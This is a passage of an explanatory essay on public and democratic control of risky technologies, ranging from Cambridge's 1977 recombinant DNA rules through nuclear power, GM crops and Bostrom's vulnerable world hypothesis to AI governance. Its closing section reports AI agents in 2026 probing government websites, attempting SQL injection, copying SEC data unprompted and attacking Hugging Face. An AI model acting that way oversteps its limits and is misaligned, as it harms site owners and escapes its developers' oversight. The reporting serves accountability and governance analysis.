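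He chose local residents instead, including a structural engineer, an infectious disease specialist, a public health nurse, a nun and a businessman who had once been mayor. None did scientific research. But the board was less neutral than Sullivan suggested. Scheffler describes one member, the Tufts University academic Sheldon Krimsky, as aligned with Science for the People, and the city's health commissioner chaired the board.

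The board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. In January 1977 it unanimously told the council that the research could go ahead, under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. It did not address the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering, which it considered outside its remit. Harvard scientists on both sides of the dispute, including the Nobel laureate George Wald, who opposed the research, told The Harvard Crimson that the board's work impressed them.

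The council passed the rules 9–0 on 7 February, with Vellucci voting in favour after his own proposal for a ban had failed. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) added several checks to the federal guidelines:

- Laboratories had to write a safety manual and submit it to a new city committee, which could inspect them.
- Each institution's own safety committee had to include a technician and an outside resident approved by the city.
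- Laboratories had to try to detect whether the bacteria were surviving in their workers, and report any unusual illness.
- P4 experiments were illegal in Cambridge. If the NIH later moved an experiment to a lower level of containment, the city's committee still had to approve the change.
- The city could fine violators $200 a day and close the laboratory.

### How research and safety fared

Scientists lost time. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained that the city forbade work that the NIH allowed. Harvard's biologists had to borrow laboratory space elsewhere until their own was ready. Walter Gilbert, who feared that the rules would delay his research, carried out important gene-cloning experiments at Porton Down, a British biological warfare laboratory.

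The city, meanwhile, enforced the rules carelessly. It accidentally repealed them in a 1978 ordinance, and by 1979 the committee was losing so many members that it could barely function. Biogen, a new biotechnology company, discovered the repeal when it applied to open a laboratory in 1980. It then worked with the city to restore the rules and extend them to industrial production.

Biogen wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and it preferred strict rules to unpredictable ones. One of its executives wrote that in Cambridge "the battle has been fought", while nearby towns remained uncertain. Another company, Genetics Institute, met that uncertainty when it first tried to settle in neighboring Somerville, which had no rules on recombinant DNA. About 200 residents came to question the plan, and the company gave up on the site. It then faced another fight in Boston, and moved to Cambridge in 1982.

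The local inquiries also found at least one problem that federal guidelines, written for laboratories in general, could not be expected to cover. Many buildings around Biogen's site used wooden sewer pipes more than a century old, which leaked into basements. Biogen agreed to sterilise its waste before it reached the sewers. But in 1982 one of its technicians poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink. Although Biogen said the bacteria were not dangerous, its president had to answer to city officials and take samples from the drains.

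Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, argue that the ordinance, then the most restrictive in the country, helped to anchor the industry in Cambridge. By 2024, ninety communities in the Boston area had rules on recombinant DNA. Cambridge Day reported in June 2026 that about 130 biotechnology companies held permits in Cambridge alone. Strict local control does not seem to have driven the industry away, but it would be too generous to credit the rules with the boom. The two universities would have attracted companies anyway, and the industry also grew quickly around San Francisco, where companies looked for towns with lighter rules.

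The board also can't claim much credit for safety, because nobody knows of a public health crisis from this research in places without such rules either. The danger was probably smaller than people had feared. Researchers fed volunteers up to ten billion of the standard laboratory bacteria, and all the bacteria died within days. In the test designed to create a dangerous organism, only one of 13 combinations made mice ill, and it did so less often than the virus alone would have. Morone and Woodhouse mention some less reassuring results, such as tumours in hamsters when scientists inserted two copies of a virus at once, but most experts thought these conditions were unlikely to arise by accident.

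Critics suspected that scientists had played down their disagreements once Congress threatened regulation. Members proposed sixteen bills in 1977, and none reached the floor. The geneticist George Church, who worked with Gilbert at the time, thinks the debate paid too much attention to accidental leaks and ignored people who might use the technique to cause harm on purpose.

Cambridge turned out better than most of the other cases. Its residents reached much the same conclusion as most scientists and added some sensible checks, though they did not save the city from a disaster that the experts had missed. They also settled the question in a way both sides could accept, and the process caused six months' delay and some inconvenience.

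### Why American nuclear power took another course

Nuclear power started with more public goodwill than gene splicing but ended with much less. Local opposition to new American plants had appeared by the 1970s and later grew into a national majority. *Generic Lessons Learned About Societal Responses to Emerging Technologies* (Stern, Wilbanks and colleagues, 2009) reports that utilities ordered no reactors after 1978 and eventually cancelled every one they had ordered after 1974. The halt in orders lasted about three decades, until a new round produced two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia, which opened in 2023 and 2024.

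In *The Demise of Nuclear Energy* (1989), Morone and Woodhouse blame the industry's decline on early decisions that were never thoroughly debated in public. The Atomic Energy Commission, a congressional committee and a few manufacturers settled on a design the navy had developed for submarines, a reactor cooled by ordinary water. Within a decade, utilities went from ordering reactors of around 200 megawatts to ordering ones of more than 1,000. At the larger size, engineers could no longer be sure that the containment building would hold after a meltdown. Utilities had ordered dozens of these reactors before outsiders had much chance to argue for smaller or different ones. Morone and Woodhouse think that different safety decisions at that stage would have preserved the public's confidence.

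This explanation is plausible, but there are several competing ones. Their earlier book stressed that scientists could test the dangers of gene splicing far more easily than those of a reactor. In 1975, a federal study led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT estimated that the worst plausible accident would kill 3,300 people soon afterwards, and that each reactor had a one in a billion chance of such an accident per year. The American Physical Society replied that both the likelihood and the damage could be considerably greater. Experts were still arguing about it ten years later, so politicians on each side could always find a distinguished scientist who agreed with them.

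Even after a real accident, people disagree about how much harm it did. Published estimates of Chernobyl's eventual death toll run from 200 to 985,000, according to The New Atlantis' *Democracy and the Nuclear Stalemate*. The highest figure is not credible, since it includes every death among the clean-up workers, whatever the cause. But the more careful estimates range from about 4,000 to at least 27,000, depending mainly on whether they include deaths from small doses spread over a large population. More public debate in the 1950s would not have removed that kind of uncertainty.

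Stern and colleagues think people learned about the real risks of reactors and reasonably wanted to slow down until someone dealt with them. They think the evidence supports this better than another explanation, that people associated reactors with nuclear bombs.

Economic conditions also discouraged utilities from ordering nuclear reactors. After the 1973 oil crisis, American demand for electricity grew much more slowly and interest rates rose, which made large, slow projects unattractive. Orders had already stopped before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, so the accident cannot have been the original cause.

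France is the case that fits Morone and Woodhouse's argument least well. Its government launched a huge reactor programme in 1974 without a parliamentary vote or much public debate, and the country still gets about two thirds of its electricity from nuclear power. Secrecy evidently does not always ruin a nuclear programme. It may do more harm in a country like the United States, where opponents can delay a project through the courts and through state and local governments.

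The strongest evidence for involving the public comes from the management of radioactive waste. American experts have long considered deep burial technically sound, but by 2009 about 60,000 tonnes of waste were still in temporary storage because no plan had enough public support. Several countries concluded that the main obstacle was social rather than technical, and have since begun to involve critics and residents earlier.

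### Voting on nuclear power in Austria and Germany

Austria held a national referendum in November 1978 on whether to start its first nuclear power station, which had already been built at Zwentendorf on the Danube. Voters rejected it by about 30,000 votes out of more than three million, with 50.5% against, and parliament then banned nuclear power stations.

Austria's vote against opening the Zwentendorf nuclear plant was binding in practice, and nobody could say the public had been ignored. But it came at the most expensive moment, after the country had paid for the plant and before it had produced any electricity. It was also partly a vote on the chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, who had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave his opponents a reason to vote no. He stayed, and won a larger majority the following year. Austria avoided the risk of an accident at Zwentendorf, but it later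 built a coal-fired power station nearby to supply some of the missing electricity, so it is unclear whether the decision saved lives overall.

After decades of protests, Germany's centre-left government agreed in 2000 to phase out nuclear power. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then reversed itself after the Fukushima accident in March 2011. It closed eight of the country's 17 reactors almost immediately, and in June parliament voted by 513 to 79 to close the rest by the end of 2022. Germany held no referendum, but large majorities of the public supported the exit, and the anti-nuclear Greens were winning elections.

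In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019) used hourly data to model how much each power plant would have produced if the closed reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost nuclear power. They estimated that the resulting air pollution caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, and that the phase-out's total cost was about $12 billion a year. To cause as many deaths, the reactors would have needed to have an accident as deadly as Chernobyl about every four years, based on the common estimate that Chernobyl killed 4,000 people.

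Deaths are a small part of the harm from a nuclear accident, so comparing monetary costs is fairer. Fukushima cost $166 billion, and the phase-out would break even only if it prevented an accident on that scale about every 14 years. Even the more pessimistic estimates put the rate of such accidents across all the world's reactors several times lower.

The study faces serious challenges. The version published in 2022 lowered the total cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, which shows how much the estimate depends on the assumptions. Supporters of the phase-out also point out that German coal power fell during the 2010s as wind and solar power grew. This is compatible with the study's claim that coal power would have fallen faster if the reactors had kept running. A political objection is harder to answer. The phase-out and the subsidies for renewable energy were parts of one programme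 with largely the same supporters, so a Germany that kept its reactors might have built fewer wind turbines. The model cannot test this because it holds renewable energy fixed.

Still, the evidence suggests that the public's choice killed people, at least in the early years, and that closing coal plants before reactors would have been safer. The last three reactors shut in April 2023. In a poll for the broadcaster ARD that month, 59% of Germans said the exit was wrong. Voters had changed their minds, but restarting a reactor that its owner has begun to dismantle is much harder than repealing a law.

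### Britain's debate on genetically modified crops

In the summer of 2003, the British government asked the public whether farmers should grow genetically modified crops commercially, without promising to follow the answer. The debate, called GM Nation?, included more than 600 local meetings, and people returned about 37,000 feedback forms. More than half of those who replied said they never wanted the crops grown in Britain.

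Anyone could attend or fill in a form, so people who already felt strongly were much more likely to take part. The organisers knew this, so they separately recruited 77 people with no particular involvement in the subject. They were less hostile at first, but many became more worried as they learned more. Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues (2005), who evaluated the debate, also surveyed a representative sample and found much more ambivalence than in the feedback forms. The public was sceptical, but less united than the forms suggested.

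The debate was also badly timed. The government's review of the science appeared only as the debate was ending, and the results of large field trials came out months later. In 2004 ministers rejected a general ban and approved one type of maize, but with conditions that led its maker, Bayer, to withdraw it within weeks. The opponents largely got what they wanted, but it is hard to tell whether the debate, the field trials or supermarkets' reluctance to sell the food had the most effect. If the crops would have been harmless and useful, farmers and consumers missed out on the benefits because of the delay and had no easy way to notice the loss.

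### Asking the public about AI

Most public exercises on AI have been more like GM Nation? than the Cambridge board, because the organisers could ignore the result. But the organisers have usually chosen participants more carefully than those of GM Nation? did.

Anthropic, an AI company, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, ran an early public consultation on AI rules in 2023. They asked about 1,000 Americans, selected to resemble the adult population, to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own rules. The company trained an experimental model on the public's version, which showed less social bias in tests. Anthropic later adopted one principle from the exercise, on respect for people with disabilities, for its commercial models.

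In early 2024 Belgium invited 60 residents, chosen by lottery, to spend three weekends discussing what Europe should do about AI. The residents wanted people to stay in control of AI systems and the public to learn more about them. The European Parliament passed the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, while they were still meeting, so their advice came too late to affect it.

OpenAI published the results of a larger exercise in August 2025. Just over 1,000 people in 19 countries compared possible answers to contested questions, and the company checked their preferences against its written rules for how its models should behave. It changed some of the rules that participants disagreed with, but rejected or postponed other changes. The sample was varied, but far too small to represent 19 countries.

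Later that year Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together several hundred people in the United States and India to discuss AI agents, which can carry out tasks such as making purchases. Meta, Microsoft and other companies supported the event but had no duty to do what the participants recommended. Participants were wary of using agents for medical or financial matters and wanted agents to ask for approval before completing an action.

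These exercises show that ordinary people can discuss AI sensibly and that companies will sometimes adopt their suggestions. But the companies mostly asked how a product should behave. Nobody asked the participants whether the company should build a more powerful model at all, which is closer to the question Cambridge put to its residents. None of the four exercises gave people real power over a decision, so none meets van Buuren's test of democratic control.

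Cambridge's board was also only advisory, but it reported to an elected council that could close a laboratory. The council's power and accountability to voters may matter more than how participants are chosen. Sullivan chose the board's members by telephoning people he thought suitable, which modern designers of citizens' assemblies would not recommend.

### Do disasters widen public control?

The historian of technology Wade Roush thinks the public often gains power because something has gone badly wrong. Roush (1994), in *Catastrophe and Control*, studied two blackouts in the north-eastern United States, the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and the gas leak at Bhopal. Each forced the release of information that companies or governments had kept to themselves. News coverage then taught people how the technology worked and who controlled it, and some used this knowledge to demand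 safer designs and a say in decisions. Roush calls the result "technological citizenship", a mixture of greater knowledge and scepticism.

The best example of the public gaining power after a disaster is a law that Congress passed in 1986, after Bhopal, which made American factories tell their neighbours which dangerous chemicals they stored and released. Germany's exit from nuclear power after Fukushima is another. But the people who gained power were often far from those who had suffered. Survivors in Bhopal spent decades fighting for adequate compensation.

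Disasters can also reduce the public's access to information. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American nuclear regulator took its public website offline and removed many documents, for fear of helping terrorists. Roush chose only disasters that attracted enormous attention, so his cases cannot show how often a disaster changes nothing.

Cambridge shows that a disaster is not necessary. There, a public warning from scientists was enough, together with a mayor who enjoyed fighting Harvard.

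If Roush is even partly right, it is harder to judge whether participation works. The public tends to get involved when a technology is already in trouble, as with American nuclear power in the 1970s. A simple comparison would then show higher costs and more conflict where the public was more involved, even if its involvement helped.

There are also too few cases, and no control groups. The closest available comparison is between Cambridge and its neighbours, where the same company met more resistance in towns that had not yet debated the issue. But Cambridge also had the universities, an unusually thorough board and a hazard that scientists could test. With only one success, nobody can say which of these factors, including the earlier debate, mattered.

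Regulators could gather better evidence on local decisions. A regulator with 40 similar plants to license could hold citizens' panels for 20 of them, chosen at random, and compare the two groups over ten years. It would have to count safety violations, near-misses, delays and lawsuits, because serious accidents are too rare to compare. If each plant had a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious accident each year, the expected total for all 40 would be only 0.4 accidents over the decade.

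## Which decisions belong at which level, and what if there is no time to consult?

Cambridge's council was well placed to rule on a gene-splicing laboratory, because its voters lived closest to the danger and would gain from the jobs. It would have been badly placed to rule on a factory whose waste flowed downriver to other towns.

Subsidiarity is the principle that the lowest level able to handle a matter should decide it. Pope Pius XI set it out in 1931, and European governments wrote it into the European Union's treaties in 1992. Small bodies usually know local conditions better, residents can more easily attend their meetings, and a bad decision affects fewer people. But a town cannot handle a danger it can neither measure nor contain.

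The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied polycentric governance, in which many bodies of different sizes make their own decisions and none controls all the others. When she compared American police departments in the 1970s, she found that small and medium-sized ones generally patrolled similar neighbourhoods at least as well as large ones did, but larger organisations ran crime laboratories more efficiently. The best size therefore depended on the task, and one city could need organisations of several sizes.

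Ostrom also found fishing villages and groups of farmers that had managed shared waters for generations under their own rules. In most of these cases, the boundaries were clear, members could watch one another, and one person's cheating did limited damage. Her findings are weaker evidence about technologies whose harm has no clear boundary.

### When harm crosses a border

Suppose a plant would bring benefits of 10 to its state and cause expected harm of 100, only 5 of it inside the state. The state gains 10 − 5 = 5, so its government approves the plant, even if nobody there is careless or corrupt. The nation as a whole loses 100 − 10 = 90, so it should refuse.

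In theory, the neighbours could pay the state to refuse. It would want slightly more than 5, and together they would avoid losing 95. But if that loss were split equally among 19 states, each would expect to lose only 5, so none would pay the full amount alone, and each would prefer the others to pay.

However, moving every decision up to the national level lets a majority impose harm on a few people. The table adds two projects and assumes that everyone votes in their own interest.

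| Project | Effect on host state | Effect on everyone else | Host decides | National majority decides | Best for the whole nation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plant | +5 | −95 | Approve | Refuse | Refuse |
| A dangerous waste dump | −50 | +10 | Refuse | Approve | Refuse |
| A safer waste store | −20 | +100 | Refuse | Approve | Approve |

Requiring both to agree would stop the first two projects, but it would also stop the third. The rest of the country could pay the host more than 20 to accept the third project and still gain, though a very poor community might also accept payment for the dump.

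### When local experiments are safe

In 1932 the American judge Louis Brandeis praised the freedom of a state to try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". It matters a great deal whether a state's policy puts other states at risk.

Suppose 50 states each decide whether to allow a technology, and each has an independent 1% chance of wrongly allowing it. If the harm stays inside the state that made the mistake, the expected number of harmed states is 0.5. A single national decision with the same 1% chance of error has the same expected number, but it harms either all 50 states or none. Separate decisions are better here because unharmed states can help a harmed one, and everyone can compare the states.

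If each of 50 states independently has a 1% chance of making a mistake that harms them all, the chance of disaster is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. The unilateralist's curse follows the same arithmetic. A single national decision with the same 1% chance of error would be about forty times less likely to cause disaster.

Local experiments also provide little guidance if the harm takes decades to appear, since other states may copy the mistake before then. For dangers that cross borders, a sensible compromise is for the higher level to set a minimum standard and let lower levels be stricter. Cambridge, for example, added its own checks to the federal rules on gene splicing.

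| Level | What it knows best | What it can enforce | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace | How people really do the job | A halt to unsafe work, if managers allow it | Dangers that build up across departments |
| Company | Its designs, tests and near-misses | Budgets, procedures and staffing | Harm to outsiders |
| Town | Local conditions, such as Cambridge's leaking wooden sewers | Land use and local inspections | Harm and benefits elsewhere |
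| State | Regional industry and geography | Many licences and pollution limits | Harm to its neighbours, especially when jobs are at stake |
| Nation | Patterns across many sites | Criminal law, national licences and export controls | Local details and harm abroad |
| World | Damage to shared air, oceans and health | Little without national governments' help | Local knowledge, and dangers that move faster than diplomacy |

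### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The lack of a strong authority above the nation matters most if one person or country can endanger everyone. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial technologies) or grey (technologies that bring both benefit and harm). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

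Nuclear bombs are difficult to make because they need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anybody could have made one from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not then have kept the method secret for long, since other physicists would have discovered it. Nor could they have removed those materials from everyday life without enormous hardship.

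Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means at least 15% of the world's population dying, or the world economy shrinking by more than half for over a decade. At present, states cannot reliably stop every individual from doing something almost everyone condemns, and the world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. Bostrom does not claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

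He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people today, would cause mass destruction whatever the punishment. Nobody knows whether devastation would take one attacker, a hundred or many thousands. If the number needed is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), persuading half of the 8,000 to change their minds would reduce the risk by only about 8%, because the remaining 4,000 would still be enough in most cases.

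Bostrom therefore considers policing that could stop almost every attempt in advance. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI checks the recordings for suspicious activity, and officers can send police or a drone. At $140 per person per year, it would cost less than 1% of the world's income. Every country would have to take part or find an equally reliable safeguard, because an engineered disease released in one lax country could kill billions elsewhere. Under subsidiarity, the decision would then belong at the global level, since no lower level could handle it.

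Waiting for clear evidence of such a danger may not work. Governments have made only limited progress on nuclear disarmament in decades, and a surveillance system would take years to build, while a blogger could explain how to misuse a new biological discovery within days of its publication. Bostrom suggests that states could build the system and leave it mostly unused. He acknowledges that this could make tyranny more likely and does not judge whether the benefits outweigh that risk.

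### Is the cure worse than the danger?

An online essay, *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, replies that a global surveillance state would itself be a catastrophic risk. States caused most of the human-made events that came closest to Bostrom's threshold. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10% of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly a fifth of Cambodia's. Having the power to prevent a disaster would not give a world government a reason to use that power well. It would want powerful weapons and AI to keep control, and if a group captured the government, there would be no foreign rival to stop them.

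This objection is serious because a single government over everyone could cause every level below it to fail at once. Bostrom raises the same worry, but the essay is right that he says too little about how to keep such a government honest.

The essay instead proposes faster innovation, arguing that this would produce protective technologies along with dangerous ones. If one dangerous invention and its remedy arrive in random order, the danger comes first half the time. If they arrive together, there is no unprotected period. But a remedy protects people only once they have it, and an attacker might need only days to do harm. Scientists developed Covid-19 vaccines in under a year, but most of the world waited much longer to receive them.

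Ćirković warns in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that harsh control can create the people it is meant to stop. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, whose suffering in China's Cultural Revolution leads her to invite an alien invasion. A novel is weak evidence, but the idea is plausible. Even if surveillance doubled the number of would-be destroyers, the earlier calculation suggests that the risk would rise by only about 8%, which successful policing could easily outweigh. The greater worry is that policing would create more would-be destroyers and then fail to stop them.

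Ćirković would rather have researchers map possible technologies in advance and identify the dangerous ones. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in Bostrom's sense, and worries about relying too heavily on governance.

Narrower controls are a better first step while nobody knows whether a black ball exists. Bostrom suggests, for example, that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a machine for making it. Controls on plutonium and enriched uranium have helped keep the number of nuclear-armed states at nine. Such controls work only when a technology depends on something scarce, so they would have failed if nuclear bombs could be made from glass and batteries.

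### How much secrecy and speed do nuclear weapons require?

Real nuclear weapons present almost the opposite problem from Bostrom's imaginary ones, because so few people control them. In her 2014 book *Thermonuclear Monarchy*, the American scholar Elaine Scarry argued that giving one person the power to launch nuclear weapons violates the US Constitution. A conventional war needs the cooperation of soldiers and factory workers, who can refuse to take part, but a nuclear attack needs only a handful of people, so the rest of the population loses the power to refuse.

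Van Buuren distinguishes the limits on public control that the weapons themselves impose from those that states have chosen. The usual argument for letting one person decide, that an incoming missile leaves only minutes to respond, applies only to retaliation. According to a 1985 American estimate, a Soviet attack on Europe would have left the president two or three days to decide whether to use nuclear weapons first. That would have been enough time to consult a small group of legislators or judges in secret.

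Even retaliation does not always have to be quick. Missile submarines should survive a first strike and could respond days or weeks later, and India plans for a delayed response. It is harder to ensure that someone with democratic authority survives to give the order. Britain's submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister for this purpose, and France appears to have arranged for an unnamed official outside the capital to take over. The public cannot judge the orders or the official because both are kept secret.

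Van Buuren sees a paradox in governments wanting an elected leader to decide before an attack can kill that leader, because this leaves no time to consult anyone else. A country could ease the problem by having legislators take turns staying away from the capital, a few at a time, with authority to decide if the leader died. They would still be a tiny group, but parliament could choose them and publish their names afterwards.

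Secrecy about intentions also limits what voters can choose. Many may want their government to threaten nuclear retaliation but never carry it out. A candidate who openly promised this would weaken the threat, so candidates who are bluffing have to sound like those who would use the weapons. Van Buuren suggests that a state could instead rely on the mere existence of its weapons to frighten enemies, which would allow a more honest debate. This approach seems more likely to deter an attack on the state itself than one on a distant ally.

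Other decisions about nuclear weapons take years, so speed cannot explain why the public has so little say in them. Slocombe (2006), in *Democratic Civilian Control of Nuclear Weapons*, writes that no country had acquired the weapons after a meaningful public debate, and that parliaments had known very little. He was a senior Pentagon official, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate. Germany and Japan debated whether to acquire them much more openly, and decided not to. In the 1970s, British governments of both main parties spent about £1 billion upgrading the country's missiles, and Parliament did not learn of the project until 1980.

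Under any policy, nobody could recall a missile in flight, and foreigners would still have no vote. Allies under another country's nuclear protection may have voted for that arrangement, but they do not control the decision to launch.

### Four partial answers

**Rules agreed in advance** let the public decide before an emergency what officials may do during one. They work best when there is a safe default. For example, a nuclear reactor can shut down automatically when instruments detect a fault. They work badly if the people they restrain can change or ignore them. At Vajont, the government let the power company fill the lake above the limit that the company's own tests had suggested.

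A rule against launching nuclear weapons first would at least narrow what a president could lawfully do. A bill first introduced in Congress in 2016 would require a declaration of war before an American first strike. But military officers would still have to recognise an illegal order within minutes and refuse it. Rules for retaliation are harder to write because neither launching nor waiting is clearly the safe default, and publishing the exact conditions could help an enemy avoid triggering them.

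**Emergency powers that expire** let a government act quickly and force it to seek permission later. But renewal can become routine. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, France's parliament extended a state of emergency six times. It ended in 2017, when a new law made some of the powers permanent. The American law professor Bruce Ackerman has proposed requiring a larger majority for each further extension, so that a minority could eventually end the emergency.

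An expiry date doesn't help when an act can't be reversed. American law generally requires the president to end military action after 60 days unless Congress approves it, with up to 30 more days for withdrawal, but a nuclear war could be over in an hour.

**Parliamentary committees with access to secrets** can question officials without informing an enemy. But their members may be unable to get independent advice or warn the public. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller learned of a secret American surveillance programme and wrote to the vice-president that he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". The rules prevented him from consulting his staff or lawyers.

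Committees can also grow too close to the agencies they oversee. The congressional committee on atomic energy had unusual access to nuclear secrets from 1946 to 1977, but it was also one of the industry's strongest supporters. Giving each committee its own security-cleared scientists and including members who oppose the programme would help. But neither measure helps if a decision must be made within minutes and the members are asleep or out of reach.

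**Review afterwards** can expose mistakes and lead to punishment for those responsible, if the records and institutions survive. After a nuclear war, it might be impossible even to establish who fired first. Secrecy can also prevent a proper review in peacetime. Van Buuren notes that the United States, the most open of the nuclear states, denied nuclear accidents and distorted their history.

Reviews are more useful after false alarms, exercises and near-misses, when people can still correct a fault. A law could require officials to publish reports of these reviews after five or ten years unless an independent judge agreed to a delay.

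### Two designs for democratic control of AI

Most important decisions about AI leave more time than a nuclear attack does. A company takes months to train and test a model, so it could consult the public before releasing it. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) describes the Democracy Levels framework, which grades how much power such a consultation has. These "levels" are different from levels such as town and nation, and the same grade could apply to a company, a regulator or a world body.

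| Grade | What the public process can do |
|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing, because the company or government decides alone |
| L1 | Give advice |
| L2 | Write a decision that takes effect unless the authority changes or vetoes it under rules set beforehand |
| L3 | Make a binding decision |
| L4 | Make binding decisions in a process that starts automatically, for example before a new model's release |
| L5 | Also decide when and how such processes take place |

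By this scale, Anthropic's 2023 consultation on chatbot rules reached L1. The oversight board set up by Meta, the owner of Facebook, reaches L4 when it rules on individual posts, but only L1 when it advises on general policy. Its members were never meant to represent the public, which is why the framework has separate criteria for whether participants are representative, well informed and hard to manipulate. Making a badly run process binding could do more harm than leaving it advisory.

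Ovadya and colleagues see a stronger case for sharing power when a decision affects outsiders, those people cannot easily opt out, and the effects are large enough to make sharing power worthwhile. The decision to release a very powerful model could meet all three conditions. Emergencies weaken the case for a high grade, though an L4 process can prepare for urgent situations that are likely to recur.

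The weakness is that companies would mostly have to give up this power voluntarily. The researchers argue that doing so could earn trust and avoid harsher regulation. Those incentives may be enough for rules about a chatbot's tone, but a company racing a rival has a strong reason to withdraw its promise when a public vote would delay a valuable product. A law or an enforceable contract would make the promise more credible.

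*Framework for Democratic AI Governance* (Ojanen, Björk and colleagues, 2026) puts more of the responsibility on governments. The framework, which comes from the EU-funded research project KT4D and the Finnish think tank Demos Helsinki, examines how AI affects participation, freedom, equality, knowledge, transparency and the rule of law at four stages: design, data, development and deployment. Private companies make many of the important choices before a product reaches the public, so checking only the finished product is too late.

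Their plan runs to 2035 and divides responsibilities among several levels. The EU would enforce its rules and help build publicly controlled computing facilities, cities would deal with problems that European rules miss, and residents would have a say in where data centres go. Between 2029 and 2032, the EU would create a permanent citizens' assembly, chosen by lottery, to guide decisions about which AI development and uses are acceptable.

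The plan is better than the Democracy Levels framework at assigning tasks to different levels of government, but less clear about how much power the public would have. An assembly that only guides decisions would reach L1 in that framework. Ojanen and colleagues surveyed 29 European AI experts in 2024, who tended to see greater citizen participation as desirable but less feasible.

The two designs could work together. The EU could set up the assembly and promise it an L2 or L4 role in a few decisions with large effects across borders, while towns decide about local data centres. If an AI system began attacking power grids, the assembly would have no time to meet. It could decide beforehand who must shut such a system down, and could review the case afterwards, but this would work only if the operators could still turn the system off.

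## Who controls advanced AI today, from company to United Nations?

In December 2026, the people best placed to switch off an advanced AI system still work for the company that built it. Governments gained power over these companies during the year but often lack the information to use it well. An incident that became public in September shows how little information they had.

### OpenAI's agents on government websites

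On 17 June 2026, AI agents looking for school statistics sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website. They also tried SQL injection, a basic hacking technique that hides a database command inside an ordinary request, but it failed. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026), the statistics seemed to match a question in a Google test for AI models, so the agents may only have been trying to answer it.

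The department heard about this on 25 September, 100 days later, from Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that had worked from public records. One source was a Portuguese web archive through which agents had sent their requests (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*). The records also showed agents probing websites of the White House, several federal departments, and agencies in five states. The lab found no sign that the agents had obtained anything that was not already public.

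OpenAI announced on 25 September that an internal review had found its agents behaving unexpectedly on websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, and with Census Bureau data (Huamani and Burke, 2026, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*). In one case, the agents had copied public information from the SEC and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being told to.

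OpenAI did not know about these incidents when they happened, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI systems go rogue and meddle with US state sites* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had "not been as fast as we would have liked" in disclosing them. OpenAI's link to the hacking attempt is less certain. Transluce first said the agents appeared to be OpenAI's, but later said it could not confidently attribute the attempt to the company.

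OpenAI paused the training of its latest models within hours of its announcement. It had also paused training in July, after two of its models attacked the AI company Hugging Face (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). In October it went further and stopped letting its most advanced models use the internet during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

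The company made these decisions itself. President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". The Education Department and the SEC said they had found no harm, but news reports don't mention any agency that had detected the agents on its own. An outside lab and the company found the problem, and only the company acted on it.

The agents did little or no damage, so the episode is best treated as a near-miss. It was unusually easy for outsiders to investigate because the agents had left traces on the public web. Transluce could not have done the same investigation if the agents had misbehaved inside OpenAI's own network.

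### Rules that companies write for themselves

A company's executives decide which models to train, how to test them and when to release them. Most leading developers have published safety policies that describe what they will do as their models become more dangerous, but they can rewrite these policies. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally if it could not show that the risk was acceptable.

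*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an argument about this between Nathan Calvin, an AI safety campaigner, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei said the company had needed more flexibility. He listed things it had done for safety to its own disadvantage, such as delaying a powerful model and supporting regulation in California. Other critics were not persuaded. In November the Center for AI Safety, a research and campaign group, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It gathered more than 1,000 signatures within a week, by the group's count.

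Boards of directors are supposed to check the executives. Anthropic has a trust whose members own no shares in the company and can appoint most of its board. OpenAI has a safety committee that can halt the release of a model. The company agreed to this in 2025, while the attorneys general of Delaware and California were deciding whether to oppose its plan to restructure as a more conventional business. Both arrangements give some power to people who do not profit directly from a release. But those people do not answer to voters, and they rely on the company's staff for most of their information.

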